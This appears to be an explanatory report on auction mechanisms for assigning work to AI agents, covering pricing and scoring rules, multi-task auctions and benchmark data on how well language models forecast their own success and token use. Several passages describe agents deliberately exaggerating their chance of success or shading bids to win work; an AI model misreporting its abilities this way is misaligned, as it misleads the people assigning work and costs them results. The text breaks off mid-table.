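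Trivedi and colleagues still argue for first-price auctions, in a forward market where agents pay for the right to answer a user's request. The rule is easy to run, and the winner can check the price because it is the winner's own bid. In a second-price auction, the winner has to trust the auctioneer's report of the best losing bid. In the example above, a dishonest assigner could tell the $4 agent that the best losing ask was $4.50 and keep the other $1.50. Agents that suspect this will shade their asks, and the auction will no longer be truthful in practice.

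A first-price auction is also safe for unsophisticated bidders. In a procurement auction, an agent that asks for at least its break-even price won't lose money on average if its estimates are right. It doesn't need a model of its rivals to do this, though a more skilled bidder may earn more. Trivedi and colleagues add that simplicity partly explains why some very large markets, such as display advertising, use first-price auctions.

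The choice therefore depends largely on trust. An assigner dealing with outside suppliers can use second-price rules if the suppliers can verify the losing bids, for example because an independent party collects them. Otherwise, first price is safer. An owner whose agents report their costs as instructed can use either rule.

### Scoring price and chance of success together

When agents differ in their chance of success, the assigner can use a scoring auction instead of taking the lowest ask. Suppose a task is worth $20 and the assigner pays only on success. Agent A asks for $4 and has a 60% chance of success, while agent B asks for $6 and has a 90% chance.

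Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, analysed government procurement in which firms bid on price and quality and the buyer ranks the bids by a scoring rule of its own design. For a task that either succeeds or fails, a natural score is the assigner's average gain if it pays the agent's ask:

score = chance of success × (value − ask)

A scores 0.6 × ($20 − $4) = $9.60 and B scores 0.9 × ($20 − $6) = $12.60, so B wins. In a first-score auction, B would receive the $6 it asked for, so it would have a reason to ask for more. In a second-score auction, B receives $9.33, the price at which its score would equal A's (0.9 × ($20 − $9.33) = $9.60). The assigner pays this only if B succeeds.

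If the stated chances are accurate, B has no reason to ask for more than its break-even price, because A's score determines what B is paid. With no penalty for failure, a break-even price of $6 at a 90% chance of success means the attempt costs B $5.40. B earns 0.9 × $9.33 = $8.40 on average and keeps $3.00 after costs, which equals its lead over A in score. When both agents ask for their break-even prices, each agent's score also equals the expected welfare from giving it the task (for B, 0.9 × $20 − $5.40 = $12.60), so the agent with the highest score creates the most value on average.

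A buyer can sometimes pay less by scoring quality below its real worth. Che found that the best scoring rule for the buyer does this, provided the buyer can commit to it. Suppose the assigner scores the task as if it were worth $15 instead of its real value of $20. A then scores $6.60 and B scores $8.10. B still wins, but its price falls from $9.33 to $7.67. However, the assigner may reject the better agent this way. If B's ask were $9, it would win narrowly at $20 but lose clearly at $15.

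The assigner should also enter its best direct assignment as a bid. If one of its own agents would bring an average gain of $8, outside bids scoring below $8 aren't worth accepting. Trivedi and colleagues similarly suggest that market platforms can enter their own models as bidders to act as a reserve price.

Scores can include other attributes, such as speed. In Agora, which auctions steps of a chain of reasoning, Zhou and colleagues weigh an agent's corrected confidence against a combined measure of price and speed. They ask eligible agents only for their confidence, and the system already has the other figures. They also raise the confidence to a power of at most 1, so small differences near certainty count for less. With a power of 0.5, for example, the gap between 95% and 99% shrinks from 4 points to 2, while the gap between 50% and 60% shrinks only from 10 points to about 7.

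### What changes if the stated chances are false

Suppose A claims to be certain of success when its real chance is 60%. Its score rises to $16, it wins, and the price that matches B's score is $7.40. A still succeeds only 60% of the time, so it collects $4.44 on average. After subtracting its $2.40 cost, A makes a profit of $2.04 from the false claim. The assigner's average gain falls from $9.60 to $7.56. B also has a reason to exaggerate, even though it would win anyway, because claiming certainty would raise its price from $9.33 to $10.40.

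Paying only on success doesn't make agents state their chances of success honestly. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, point out that if attempts cost nothing, every agent would claim a 100% chance under this rule, because failure carries no penalty. Paying a fixed amount regardless of the result is worse. In an example by Ramchurn and colleagues, a task is worth 300, and a contractor with a cost of 100 and a 50% chance of success claims it is certain to succeed. It wins the job, receives 180 whatever happens, and makes a profit of 80.

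Porter and colleagues solve the problem by basing the winner's payment on the result and the runner-up's score, a rule that Chen and colleagues later used for language models. B would receive $20 − $9.60 = $10.40 for a success and owe $9.60 for a failure. That averages $8.40, the same as under the second-score rule with honest reports. If A claimed it was certain to succeed, it would receive $7.40 for a success and owe $12.60 for a failure, losing $3.00 on average after its costs. Under the same rule, the contractor would lose 70 on average instead of making a profit of 80.

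The rule is easier to understand as a forward auction, in which agents bid for the right to do the task and collect $20 on success. That right is worth $12.60 to B and $9.60 to A, so under second-price rules B pays $9.60 for it, whether B succeeds or fails. Before its own costs, B gains $10.40 if it succeeds and loses $9.60 if it fails. The assigner doesn't need to ask for a chance of success, because each agent includes its own estimate in its bid. The assigner gains $9.60 in either case, so the agent bears all the risk.

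That risk is the main practical drawback. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the payments and fines may be very large, and a small supplier may be unable to pay them. They note that an assigner can scale the payments down if it can verify costs and actions after the work is done. Fradkin and Krishnan's live system used a milder deterrent, a penalty that grew with the agent's stated confidence. Claiming 100% confidence instead of 60% increased the penalty for failure by about 36%. This discourages exaggeration but doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy.

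The assigner can also adjust the stated chances using its own records. Ramchurn and colleagues combine reports from several parties into a weighted average, while making payment depend on the result. Suppose A claims 100% and the assigner's records show 60%. With equal weights, the estimate is 80%, and A's score of $12.80 still narrowly beats B's. If the assigner gives the claim a weight of one quarter, the estimate is 70%, A's score falls to $11.20 and B wins. But the less weight the assigner gives to claims, the less it can learn from an agent that knows something new about the task.

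None of these payment rules can correct an honest mistake, but payment by result makes the agent bear the loss, which may eventually lead its owner to bid more cautiously.

### Checking the work, paying and trying again

The award message should contain everything the winner needs to start. In Smith's protocol, a bidder could list items it lacked, such as a procedure, and the manager would send them with the award. Under FIPA's standard, the manager also notifies the losing bidders, which frees them to commit to other work. Smith left out these notices because they would have greatly increased the number of messages.

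For long tasks, Smith's contractors could send interim reports, and the manager could terminate the contract. An assigner can use such reports to stop an attempt that is clearly going wrong, but the contract should specify who bears the costs up to that point. The contract should also set a time limit, such as the 900 seconds Fradkin and Krishnan gave each attempt.

Under FIPA's standard, the winner reports that it has finished, sends the result or announces a failure. When money depends on the outcome, the assigner shouldn't rely on the winner's own report that the work is good. Trivedi and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party holds the reward until the work passes a set of tests or an independent grader approves it. Escrow also protects the winner from an assigner that accepts good work and then refuses to pay.

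If the winner fails, Smith's manager can announce the task again. Fradkin and Krishnan instead went to the next-highest eligible bid, barred the failed agent from trying again and allowed at most two attempts. Using the next bid is faster than announcing the task again, but the agents made those bids before anyone knew that the winner would fail. If B fails at a task it had a 90% chance of completing, the task is probably harder than it looked, and A's estimate of 60% may be too high.

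A new auction lets the remaining agents revise their estimates, particularly if the announcement includes a record of the failed attempt. The auction is worth the delay when the task is valuable and the record contains useful evidence. For an urgent, low-value task, the assigner can take the next bid if its score would still be positive with a lower chance of success.

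## How to auction many tasks that affect one another

An assigner with several tasks can hold a separate auction for each, which works well if an agent's cost for one task doesn't depend on which others it wins. But suppose the software company has two bugs in its invoicing module, and two agents, X and Y, are each certain to fix them. X spends $1.20 on reading the module and 80 cents on each fix. Y spends 80 cents on reading the module, $1.00 on fixing bug 1 and $1.60 on fixing bug 2. An agent that takes both bugs reads the module only once.

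| | Bug 1 alone | Bug 2 alone | Both bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.80 |
| Agent Y | $1.80 | $2.40 | $3.40 |

In separate auctions, Y makes the lowest bid for bug 1 and X makes the lowest bid for bug 2, for a total cost of $3.80. X could fix both for $2.80, but it has no way to offer that saving. It could bid $1.40 per bug in the hope of winning both, but if it won only one, it would lose 60 cents.

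Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006), in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, call this positive synergy, meaning tasks cost an agent less together than separately. With negative synergy they cost more together, as when tasks compete for one agent's time. If X can fix only one bug before tomorrow's release but wins both auctions, one fix will be late.

The loss from separate auctions has no fixed limit. Koenig and colleagues give an example with a row of robots and a parallel row of targets. If ten robots stand 1 metre apart and the targets are 100 metres away, each robot wins the target opposite it, and they travel 1,000 metres in total. A single robot could visit all ten targets in 109 metres.

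Several procedures take these links into account, and the best choice depends on how the tasks affect one another.

| Situation | Procedure | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent can take only one task | Bertsekas's auction algorithm | Total gain within a chosen margin of the best |
| Some tasks are cheaper together | Sequential auctions | At most twice the lowest total cost, for robots' travel |
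| No central program can collect the bids | Consensus-based bundle algorithm | At least half the best total gain, if tasks don't make each other cheaper |
| Any mixture of links | Combinatorial auction | The lowest total cost, if the assigner can compute it |

### Solving a cost table with rising prices

When each agent can take only one task, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment centrally. Bertsekas, in *Auction Algorithms*, describes an alternative from 1979 in which the agents bid against one another. Every task starts with a price of zero. An agent without a task picks the one that offers it the largest gain after subtracting the price. It then raises that task's price by

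best gain − second-best gain + ε

where ε is a small positive number chosen in advance. The bidder takes the task, and any agent that held it has to bid again. The process stops when every agent has a task.

In the earlier cost table, agent A's costs were 1 for task 1 and 2 for task 2, and agent B's were 2 and 10. If each task is worth 20, the gains are 19 and 18 for A, and 18 and 10 for B. With ε at 0.4, the auction takes three rounds.

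| Round | Bidder | Gain from task 1 after price | Gain from task 2 after price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 19 | 18 | Task 1 rises to 1.4 |
| 2 | B | 16.6 | 10 | Task 1 rises to 8.4 |
| 3 | A | 10.6 | 18 | Task 2 rises to 7.8 |

B keeps task 1 and A keeps task 2, for a total cost of 4, the lowest possible. B raised the price of task 1 so far because its only alternative, task 2, was much worse. The higher price made task 2 the better choice for A.

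At the final prices, each agent's task is within ε of its favourite, so the total gain for n agents is always within n × ε of the best. In the example, this margin is 0.8. All the gains are whole numbers, so any assignment worse than the best would fall short by at least 1, and this one must therefore be the best. With whole-number gains, any ε below 1/n guarantees the best assignment.

Without the minimum bid increment ε, the auction might never end. If three agents want the same two equally good tasks and the third task is worthless, each bidder raises the price by zero, and the agents keep displacing one another. A tiny ε ends the cycle, but only after many small price increases. For many problems, the number of rounds is roughly proportional to the largest gain divided by ε. The usual remedy is to run the auction with a large ε first, then run it again with a smaller ε, starting from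 the first run's final prices. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) adds a cooperative form of bidding that detects such a deadlock and resolves it for the whole group at once.

For a small cost table on one computer, this method has little advantage over the Hungarian algorithm. It is more useful when each agent holds its own cost figures, because agents can bid at the same time and even work from slightly outdated prices. Repeated runs weaken that advantage because, as Liu and Shell argue in *Optimal Market-based Multi-Robot Task Allocation via Strategic Pricing*, they require too much communication between robots. Liu and Shell's own method also finds the best assignment, but a seller raises the prices of all contested tasks just enough to make one bidder switch to another task.

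Both methods rely on agents following the bidding rule, so they suit agents that share a single owner. They also require a fixed cost in each cell, so they can't account for the saving on the two bugs.

### Auctioning one task at a time

Sequential auctions can capture part of that saving. Robotics researchers developed them for teams of robots that have to visit many places, and the procedure has four steps:

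1. Each agent calculates how much each remaining task would add to its total cost, given the tasks it has already won.
2. It bids that increase.
3. The lowest bid on any task wins that task.
4. The agents recalculate and bid again until no tasks remain.

In the two-bug example, Y wins bug 1 in the first round with a bid of $1.80. Bug 2 would now cost Y only another $1.60, because Y will already have read the module. X still bids $2.00, so Y wins again. The total is $3.40, less than $3.80 but more than the $2.80 X would need for both.

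*Simple Auctions with Performance Guarantees for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Lagoudakis, Berhault and colleagues, 2004) shows that no known method can quickly find the best allocation for a team of robots in every large case, even when the robots know the terrain. Koenig and colleagues prove that, when the goal is to minimise the total distance travelled, a sequential auction gives a total at most twice the shortest possible. In some cases it is 1.5 times the shortest. The proof assumes that the distance between two places is the same for every robot and in both directions, and that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

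AI agents rarely meet those conditions, since their costs differ. Suppose X has to spend $2.00 reading a module and then 10 cents on each of ten bugs, while Y spends $2.00 on every bug. Y underbids X by 10 cents in every round and fixes all ten for $20.00, though X could have fixed them for $3.00. The factor of two therefore doesn't carry over to software work in general.

Two changes to the procedure help. The first, from *Agent Coordination with Regret Clearing* (Koenig, 2008), is to award the task with the largest gap between its best and second-best bids, because giving that task to the wrong agent would cost the most. For the original two bugs, the gap is 20 cents for bug 1 and 40 cents for bug 2, so X wins bug 2 first. X then needs only another 80 cents for bug 1 and wins that too, for a total of $2.80. The same rule finds the best assignment in the earlier cost table, where taking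 the lowest bid first would give a total of 11 instead of 4. In Koenig's experiments, it lowered costs in three of four settings. But it doesn't help with the ten bugs, because every gap is the same and Y always has the lower bid.

The other change is to let agents bid on small groups of tasks in each round, as Koenig (2007) proposes in *Sequential Bundle-Bid Single-Sale Auction Algorithms for Decentralized Control*. If the assigner awards two of the ten bugs in the first round, X can offer to fix a pair for $2.20, while Y would need $4.00. X wins, and every later bug costs it only 10 cents. For a given group size, each agent submits the same number of bids per round however many tasks there are.

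Agents can sometimes base their bids on estimates. In *Optimized Algorithms for Multi-Agent Routing* (Kishimoto and Sturtevant, 2008), simulated robots estimated distances from a simplified map. On large maps, this made planning about a hundred times faster and lengthened the routes by only a few percent.

Some evidence also comes from real robots. In *A first step toward testing multiagent coordination mechanisms on multi-robot teams*, Özgelen, Schneider and colleagues had four small robots visit 20 points in a model office. Auctioning the points one at a time made allocation slower than assigning them to the robots in turn, but it reduced total running time, distance, idle time and near collisions. However, assigning points in turn ignored distance, so the experiment shows that using distance information helps and can't show whether bidding itself adds anything.

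Sequential auctions give independent suppliers a reason to bid strategically. If X receives what it bids, it can bid $1.70 for bug 1, less than its cost, and then $2.30 for bug 2. If Y keeps bidding its real costs, X wins both and collects $4.00 for work that costs it $2.80.

### Agreeing without a central auctioneer

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents the consensus-based bundle algorithm, designed for vehicles or robots that may be unable to reach a central program reliably. The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, each agent builds an ordered list of tasks, repeatedly adding the task that would most increase its total gain, provided its bid beats the highest bid it knows of for that task. In the second, neighbouring agents exchange their records of the highest bid for each task and who made it. An agent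 that finds it has been outbid drops the task and every task it added later, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would keep the lost task. The phases repeat until the records agree and no agent changes its list.

With the same cost table, if each task is worth 20 and each agent can take only one, A and B both start with task 1, for gains of 19 and 18. After they compare records, B gives up task 1 and takes task 2 for a gain of 10. The total gain is 29, or 81% of the best possible 36.

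Choi and colleagues prove that the agents end up with no conflicting assignments, even if they start with different information. When their information agrees, the total gain is at least half the best possible. The guarantee requires that winning one task never makes another more valuable to the same agent. The two bugs don't meet this condition, because an agent that has won one of them can fix the other with less work. Whitten, Choi and colleagues extend the method to tasks whose value depends on whether or when agents do other tasks (*Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*). A version by Guillet, Grand and Lesire lets agents or people bid on another agent's behalf, so an operator can take over some or all of the decisions.

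If a central program can already reach every language-model agent, a sequential auction is simpler and avoids the repeated exchanges between neighbours.

### Bidding on combinations of tasks

A combinatorial auction lets agents bid on any group of tasks. X and Y submit all six figures from the table at the start of this section. The assigner then compares every way to divide the work. Giving both bugs to X costs $2.80, giving both to Y costs $3.40, and giving each agent one costs $3.80 or $4.40, depending on who gets which. The assigner picks the cheapest option, so X gets both bugs.

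Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, or VCG payments, extend the second-price rule to this case. Each winner receives

lowest total cost without that agent − cost of the other agents' work in the chosen assignment

Without X, the cheapest option would be to give both bugs to Y for $3.40. The other agents do no work in the chosen assignment, so X receives $3.40 and makes a profit of 60 cents, which is the amount X saves the group by taking part.

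An agent can't change what the lowest total cost would be if it were absent, so it can raise its profit only by helping the assigner find the assignment with the lowest real total cost. It does this by reporting its own costs truthfully. With a single task, the rule reduces to the second-price auction. The argument assumes that each owner enters only once, since an owner who bids under several names can sometimes profit from doing so.

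Auctioning groups of tasks can require too much computation. Ten tasks form 1,023 possible groups and thirty form more than a billion, so agents can't bid on them all. Choosing the winners is hard even when each agent bids on only a few groups, because accepting a bid for bugs 1 and 2 rules out every other bid that includes either bug, which may force the assigner to take a worse bid for bug 3. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. Koenig and colleagues add that even calculating a bid for one group can be NP-hard, as it is for a robot that has to find the shortest route through many targets.

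Approximate methods are faster, but with them, VCG payments generally no longer make honest reporting each agent's best strategy. The method may miss the best assignment when everyone is honest, so an agent can gain by misreporting its costs to steer the method towards a different result.

A practical solution is to allow group bids only for tasks that are likely to share work. Suppose the company has 20 bugs, four in each of five modules, and savings arise only within a module. Each agent then needs at most 15 bids per module, or 75 in all, compared with more than a million if it bid on every possible group. The company can hold a separate auction for each module and find the optimal assignment in each, as long as no agent wins more work than it has time for. When one task needs the output of another, each agent can instead sell its unfinished work to the next agent in the chain.

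### Finishing all the work as early as possible

Minimizing the agents' total working time doesn't guarantee an early finish. Suppose there are ten agents and ten tasks. The fastest agent takes 60 minutes per task, and the others take 61. A VCG auction that minimizes total working time gives all ten tasks to the fastest agent, which finishes after 600 minutes. If each agent did one task, all ten tasks would be done after 61 minutes.

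Nisan and Ronen studied this problem for self-interested computers, each of which privately knows how long it needs for each task. The assigner wants to minimise the time at which the last machine finishes. They showed that the VCG auction can take up to n times as long as the best schedule, where n is the number of machines, and conjectured that no truthful auction without randomness could guarantee better. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. The limit holds even if the assigner has unlimited computing power.

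A small example shows how requiring truthfulness can make the work take longer. Suppose two agents must divide four tasks, each of which takes either agent an hour, and a truthful auction gives them two each. Now suppose the first agent can do its own two tasks in a minute each but would need 61 minutes for either of the others. Moving one task from the second agent to the first would let them finish everything in 63 minutes. But a truthful auction can't change an agent's assignment when the agent reports less time for the tasks it has and more for the tasks it doesn't have, so the second agent keeps both of its tasks and the work takes two hours. The full proof by Christodoulou and colleagues uses this restriction to construct cases in which one agent gets everything while the others could have finished the work almost n times sooner.

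Randomising the auction roughly halves the worst-case ratio of its finishing time to the shortest possible one. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, proved that with n agents, no randomised auction in which honesty maximises an agent's average profit can guarantee a ratio below (n + 1)/2. A known auction achieves (n + 5)/2. With ten agents, the best possible guarantee is therefore between 5.5 and 7.5 times the shortest finishing time.

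An assigner's options for meeting a deadline depend first on whether the agents need an incentive to report their times honestly. If an owner's agents report as instructed, the theorem doesn't apply, and the owner can use an ordinary scheduling program or a sequential auction with a different bid. *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005) analyses bidding rules for several team goals. When the goal is to finish early, each agent bids the total time it would need for all its tasks, including the new one. In the ten-agent example, the fastest agent would bid 60 minutes for its first task and 120 for its second, so the other tasks would go to the other agents. This is still a rule of thumb. For robots, Kishimoto and Sturtevant give a worst-case factor of 2n for the longest route, compared with 2 for total distance.

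Outside suppliers are harder to schedule, but the theorem describes the worst case, and the assigner may know enough to avoid it. If the sizes of the tasks are public and the agents differ only in overall speed, a truthful auction can find the best schedule. If the agents are similar, the assigner can limit each of them to one or two tasks before seeing any bids and use VCG payments within that limit. This would solve the ten-agent example, but it would work badly if only one agent were suited to the tasks. Nisan and Ronen also showed that the assigner can do better if it can verify how long each task took and pay accordingly.

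### Matching batches of requests to language models

*IEMAS* applies VCG payments to language-model agents that serve many clients at once. The shared context is the conversation history. When a model answers a follow-up question, it can reuse its KV cache, the stored calculations from earlier in the conversation. A different model would have to process the whole conversation again, just as a new agent would have to read the invoicing module.

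The system collects requests into small batches, for example until it has 16 or the oldest has waited 10 milliseconds. It then handles each batch in five steps:

1. For every pairing of a request and an agent, it estimates answer quality, delay and cost from the agent's workload and how much of the conversation it has already processed.
2. It calculates each pairing's value to the client minus its cost and discards pairings with a negative result.
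3. It finds the matching with the highest total, without exceeding any agent's capacity.
4. It charges each client the cost of the service plus any loss its request imposes on other clients.
5. It compares the results with the estimates and updates them.

Suppose two requests compete for an agent's last free place. Serving either would cost $1. After that cost, one would create $5 of value and the other $3. The more valuable request gets the place, and its client pays $4, which covers the $1 cost and the other client's $3 loss.

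The matching is quick to compute because the value of a pairing doesn't depend on the other pairings in the batch. The system takes into account the context an agent already has, but it doesn't consider bids on groups of future requests. An assigner could handle the two bugs the same way by waiting until the first is fixed, then crediting that agent for having read the module. This is simpler than a combinatorial auction, but it would miss the best plan if the wrong agent got the first bug.

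The system's designers compared it with four learned routers and random choice, using small Llama and Qwen models. They tested on conversations (CoQA), questions about long texts (QuAC) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). Cost is measured in the system's own units, and delay is the time until the first token of the answer.

| Test | *IEMAS* cost | Cheapest alternative | *IEMAS* delay | Fastest alternative |
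|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 6.94 | 9.53 (RouterDC) | 355 ms | 342 ms (GMTRouter) |
| QuAC | 15.87 | 15.37 (MFRouter) | 162 ms | 189 ms (random choice) |
| HotpotQA | 28.69 | 34.18 (RouterDC) | 284 ms | 372 ms (GMTRouter) |

The advertised 35% cost reduction for *IEMAS* is relative to MFRouter on CoQA. Compared with RouterDC, which was cheaper than MFRouter on that test, the saving was 27%. *IEMAS* also reused much more earlier work on CoQA, finding 80% of the text it needed in the cache, against 53% for the best alternative. Total welfare, which includes answer quality, grew fastest under *IEMAS* over 160 conversation turns, though two of the routers were close behind.

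These results support matching requests jointly and keeping track of what each agent has already processed. They provide little evidence about the value of asking agents for bids, because the system calculates each agent's cost from its token use and known prices, and its proof of truthfulness covers only the clients. The guarantee that client payments cover the agents' costs also assumes that the system knows those costs. If independent suppliers had private costs, the assigner would have to pay them enough to report those costs honestly, and the clients' payments might no longer be enough.

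VCG payments also add computation, because the system has to solve the matching again without each request in turn, so a batch of 16 requests needs 17 solutions. To limit this, *IEMAS* divides agents into specialised groups and first sends each request to a suitable group. In a simulation with 100 agents and 200 tasks, more groups sharply reduced computing time and lowered welfare only slightly. Grouping worked well only when tasks and agents were divided by the same criteria. When only the tasks or only the agents were grouped, too many tasks competed for the few strong agents, and welfare fell.

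## Check whether bids would tell you anything new

An auction can beat direct assignment only if the bids contain information the assigner doesn't have. An agent that fixes 70% of bugs and states a 70% chance of success on every bug is right on average, but the assigner could have found that figure in its own records. The agent's bids would be useful if they showed which bugs it can fix.

### What private information is worth

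Fradkin and Krishnan use a simple model to put a value on this information. A cheap agent and a strong one each find out, before bidding, whether they can do the task, while the assigner knows only how often each succeeds. Suppose success is worth $10, the cheap agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and the strong agent costs $3 and succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose also that the two succeed independently. The table gives the value of the work minus its cost in each of the four possible situations.

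| Who can do the task | Probability | Cheap agent only | Strong agent only | Both at once | Cheap first, then strong | Informed bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | $9 | $7 | $6 | $9 | $9 |
| Only the strong agent | 40% | −$1 | $7 | $6 | $6 | $7 |
| Only the cheap agent | 10% | $9 | −$3 | $6 | $9 | $9 |
| Neither | 10% | −$1 | −$3 | −$4 | −$4 | $0 |
| Average | | $4.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $6.50 | $7.30 |

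With informed bids, the cheapest agent that can do the task gets it, and neither agent attempts a task that both would fail. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that, under these assumptions, informed bidding never does worse than using either agent alone or both at once.

The model leaves out a cascade that starts with the cheap agent and checks its work. The cascade averages $6.50, so it captures $1.50 of the $2.30 that informed bids would add to the best fixed choice, without any bids. The other 80 cents is lost to the cheap agent's wasted attempts (50 cents on average) and the strong agent's attempts at impossible tasks (30 cents).

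That gap widens if the agents tend to fail on the same tasks. If the strong agent can do everything the cheap one can, informed bids average $6.60, the cascade $5.50 and the strong agent alone $5.00. Informed bids also have a bigger advantage when there is no reliable check, when a failed attempt does damage, or when there is no time for a second attempt.

Real agents have hints at best. Suppose only the cheap agent has one, and the assigner uses the cheap agent when the hint is favourable and the strong agent otherwise. If the hint is right 60% of the time, this averages $5.00, the same as always using the strong agent. The hint has to be right 90% of the time for the average to match the cascade's.

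### How well models forecast their own results

Fradkin and Krishnan built MarketBench to find out whether language models have this kind of self-knowledge. It uses 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. The researchers asked six models to estimate their chance of fixing each bug in one attempt and the number of tokens they would use, then compared these estimates with the results of actual attempts.

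| Model | Actual success | Average stated chance | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 14,800 | 35,800 | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 18,300 | 53,100 | +0.018 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | 1,800 | 56,000 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | 2,900 | 25,000 | −0.195 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | 2,600 | 4,000 | −0.111 |
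| GPT-5 mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | 2,600 | 28,300 | −0.305 |

The skill column uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 after a success and 0.81 after a failure, so lower scores are better. Skill is positive if the model's forecasts score better than a constant forecast equal to its average success rate.

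The models were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated chances of success did not match their actual success rates well. Their success rates were within about 5 points of one another, but their average stated chances spanned more than 30 points. Only the two Claude models had positive skill, and it was slight.

A bidder can be "right on average and still useless for allocation", as Krishnan puts it in *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, a blog post written with Fradkin. The assigner could easily correct a constant bias, for example by adding 17 points to every GPT-5.2 forecast. But the figures in the table imply that removing each model's average bias would bring GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini only to a skill of about zero, where their forecasts would be no better than always predicting the model's own success rate. Opus would reach about 0.07. A correction that also pulled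 extreme forecasts towards the average might recover a little more.

The token forecasts were much worse. According to the post, the median estimate was a fifth of actual use, and for Gemini it was a fiftieth. (The paper's main text gives a fiftieth as the overall figure, but its appendix agrees with the post.) Because the models underestimated by different factors, the one that looks cheapest may not be. In the table, Opus's average estimate is 41% of its actual use and Gemini's is 3%.

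These errors distort agents' bids. If an agent spends 20 cents per attempt, has an 80% chance of success, and is paid only when it succeeds, with no penalty for failure, it should bid at least 25 cents to break even. If it expects to use only a fifth of the tokens it needs, it will bid 5 cents and lose an average of 16 cents per attempt.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in eight models, even though the agents could explore the coding environment before estimating. Every model underestimated its use, and the correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39 at best. Some of the error is probably unavoidable, because when the same model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest.

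### What overconfidence does to an auction

An overconfident agent bids too low and wins work at a loss. In the earlier example of a 20-cent attempt, a $2 penalty and an 80% chance of success, the break-even bid was 75 cents. If the same agent believes its chance is 93%, it bids ($0.20 + $2 × 0.07) / 0.93 = $0.37 and loses about 30 cents per attempt on average.

The auction also tends to select whichever agent overestimates most. Suppose three agents have the same costs and the same 80% chance of success, but state 67%, 80% and 93%. Their forecasts are correct on average, but their break-even bids are $1.28, $0.75 and $0.37, so the agent that states 93% wins every time.

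The effect appears in Fradkin and Krishnan's simulated auctions, where each model bid alone against a random reserve of up to $1. They calculated each model's break-even bid from its own forecasts, with a $2 penalty. Profits are in cents, averaged per task.

| Model | Auctions won | Profit it expected | Actual profit | Profit with perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.6% | 35.3 | 30.3 | 39.1 |
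| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | 6.2 | 6.4 | 28.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | 7.7 | 8.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.6% | 5.4 | 5.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.3% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 22.7 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of the tasks, yet Gemini won almost 16 times as many auctions. With a $2 penalty for failure, an agent that states less than a two-thirds chance of success must be paid more than $1 to break even, assuming the attempt costs it nothing. GPT-5.2 stated 63% on average, so it usually bid too high to win tasks it could have done.

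The overconfident Gemini made the largest profit of the six, but it was bidding alone. Its profit doesn't show that overconfidence helps in a market with rivals, where an overconfident model can take work from a better-suited one.

### The market against a central chooser

Fradkin and Krishnan ran a live market in which the six models competed for 50 of the tasks. Each attempt was a single patch, written without running any tests. They compared the market with GPT-5.2 working alone under the same limits, and with their central chooser, which used GPT-5.2 Pro.

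| System | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Central chooser | 27 |
| Market with track records | 28 |

In the comparison that held everything else equal, the central chooser solved four more tasks than the market. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the gap to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and performed poorly. They then gave each model a summary of its success rate and overconfidence on other tasks, and told it to start from that rate, subtract any past overconfidence, and go higher only if the task showed direct signs of being easy. With this change, the market solved 28 tasks.

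None of these differences is reliable. The first and second market runs used nominally the same system, yet they differ by six tasks, which is more than the gap between the market and the chooser. Even the first run's lead over GPT-5.2 alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). If the two systems' results were independent, detecting a true gap of four tasks in 50 would take roughly 600 tasks per system.

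The tools mattered more than the method of assignment, since GPT-5.2's own total rose from 24 to 37 when it could run tests and revise its work. In another run, with OpenAI's Codex coding tool and twice the time limit, it solved 35 but used 321 million tokens. The first market run used 5.8 million, and GPT-5.2 alone used 4.4 million.

### Forecasts from newer models

Models from the second half of 2026 are more capable, but many still misjudge what they can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed unsuitable entries, which left 87. The model solved nine, which is impressive for open problems, but its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54.

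*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested forecasts on tasks closer to a typical agent's work, such as configuring systems and repairing code through a command line. It compared GLM-5.2, a leading open model, with two models small enough to run on a personal device. The table gives results for an easier and a harder set of these tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Actual success | Average overestimate |
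|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 10% | 51 points |
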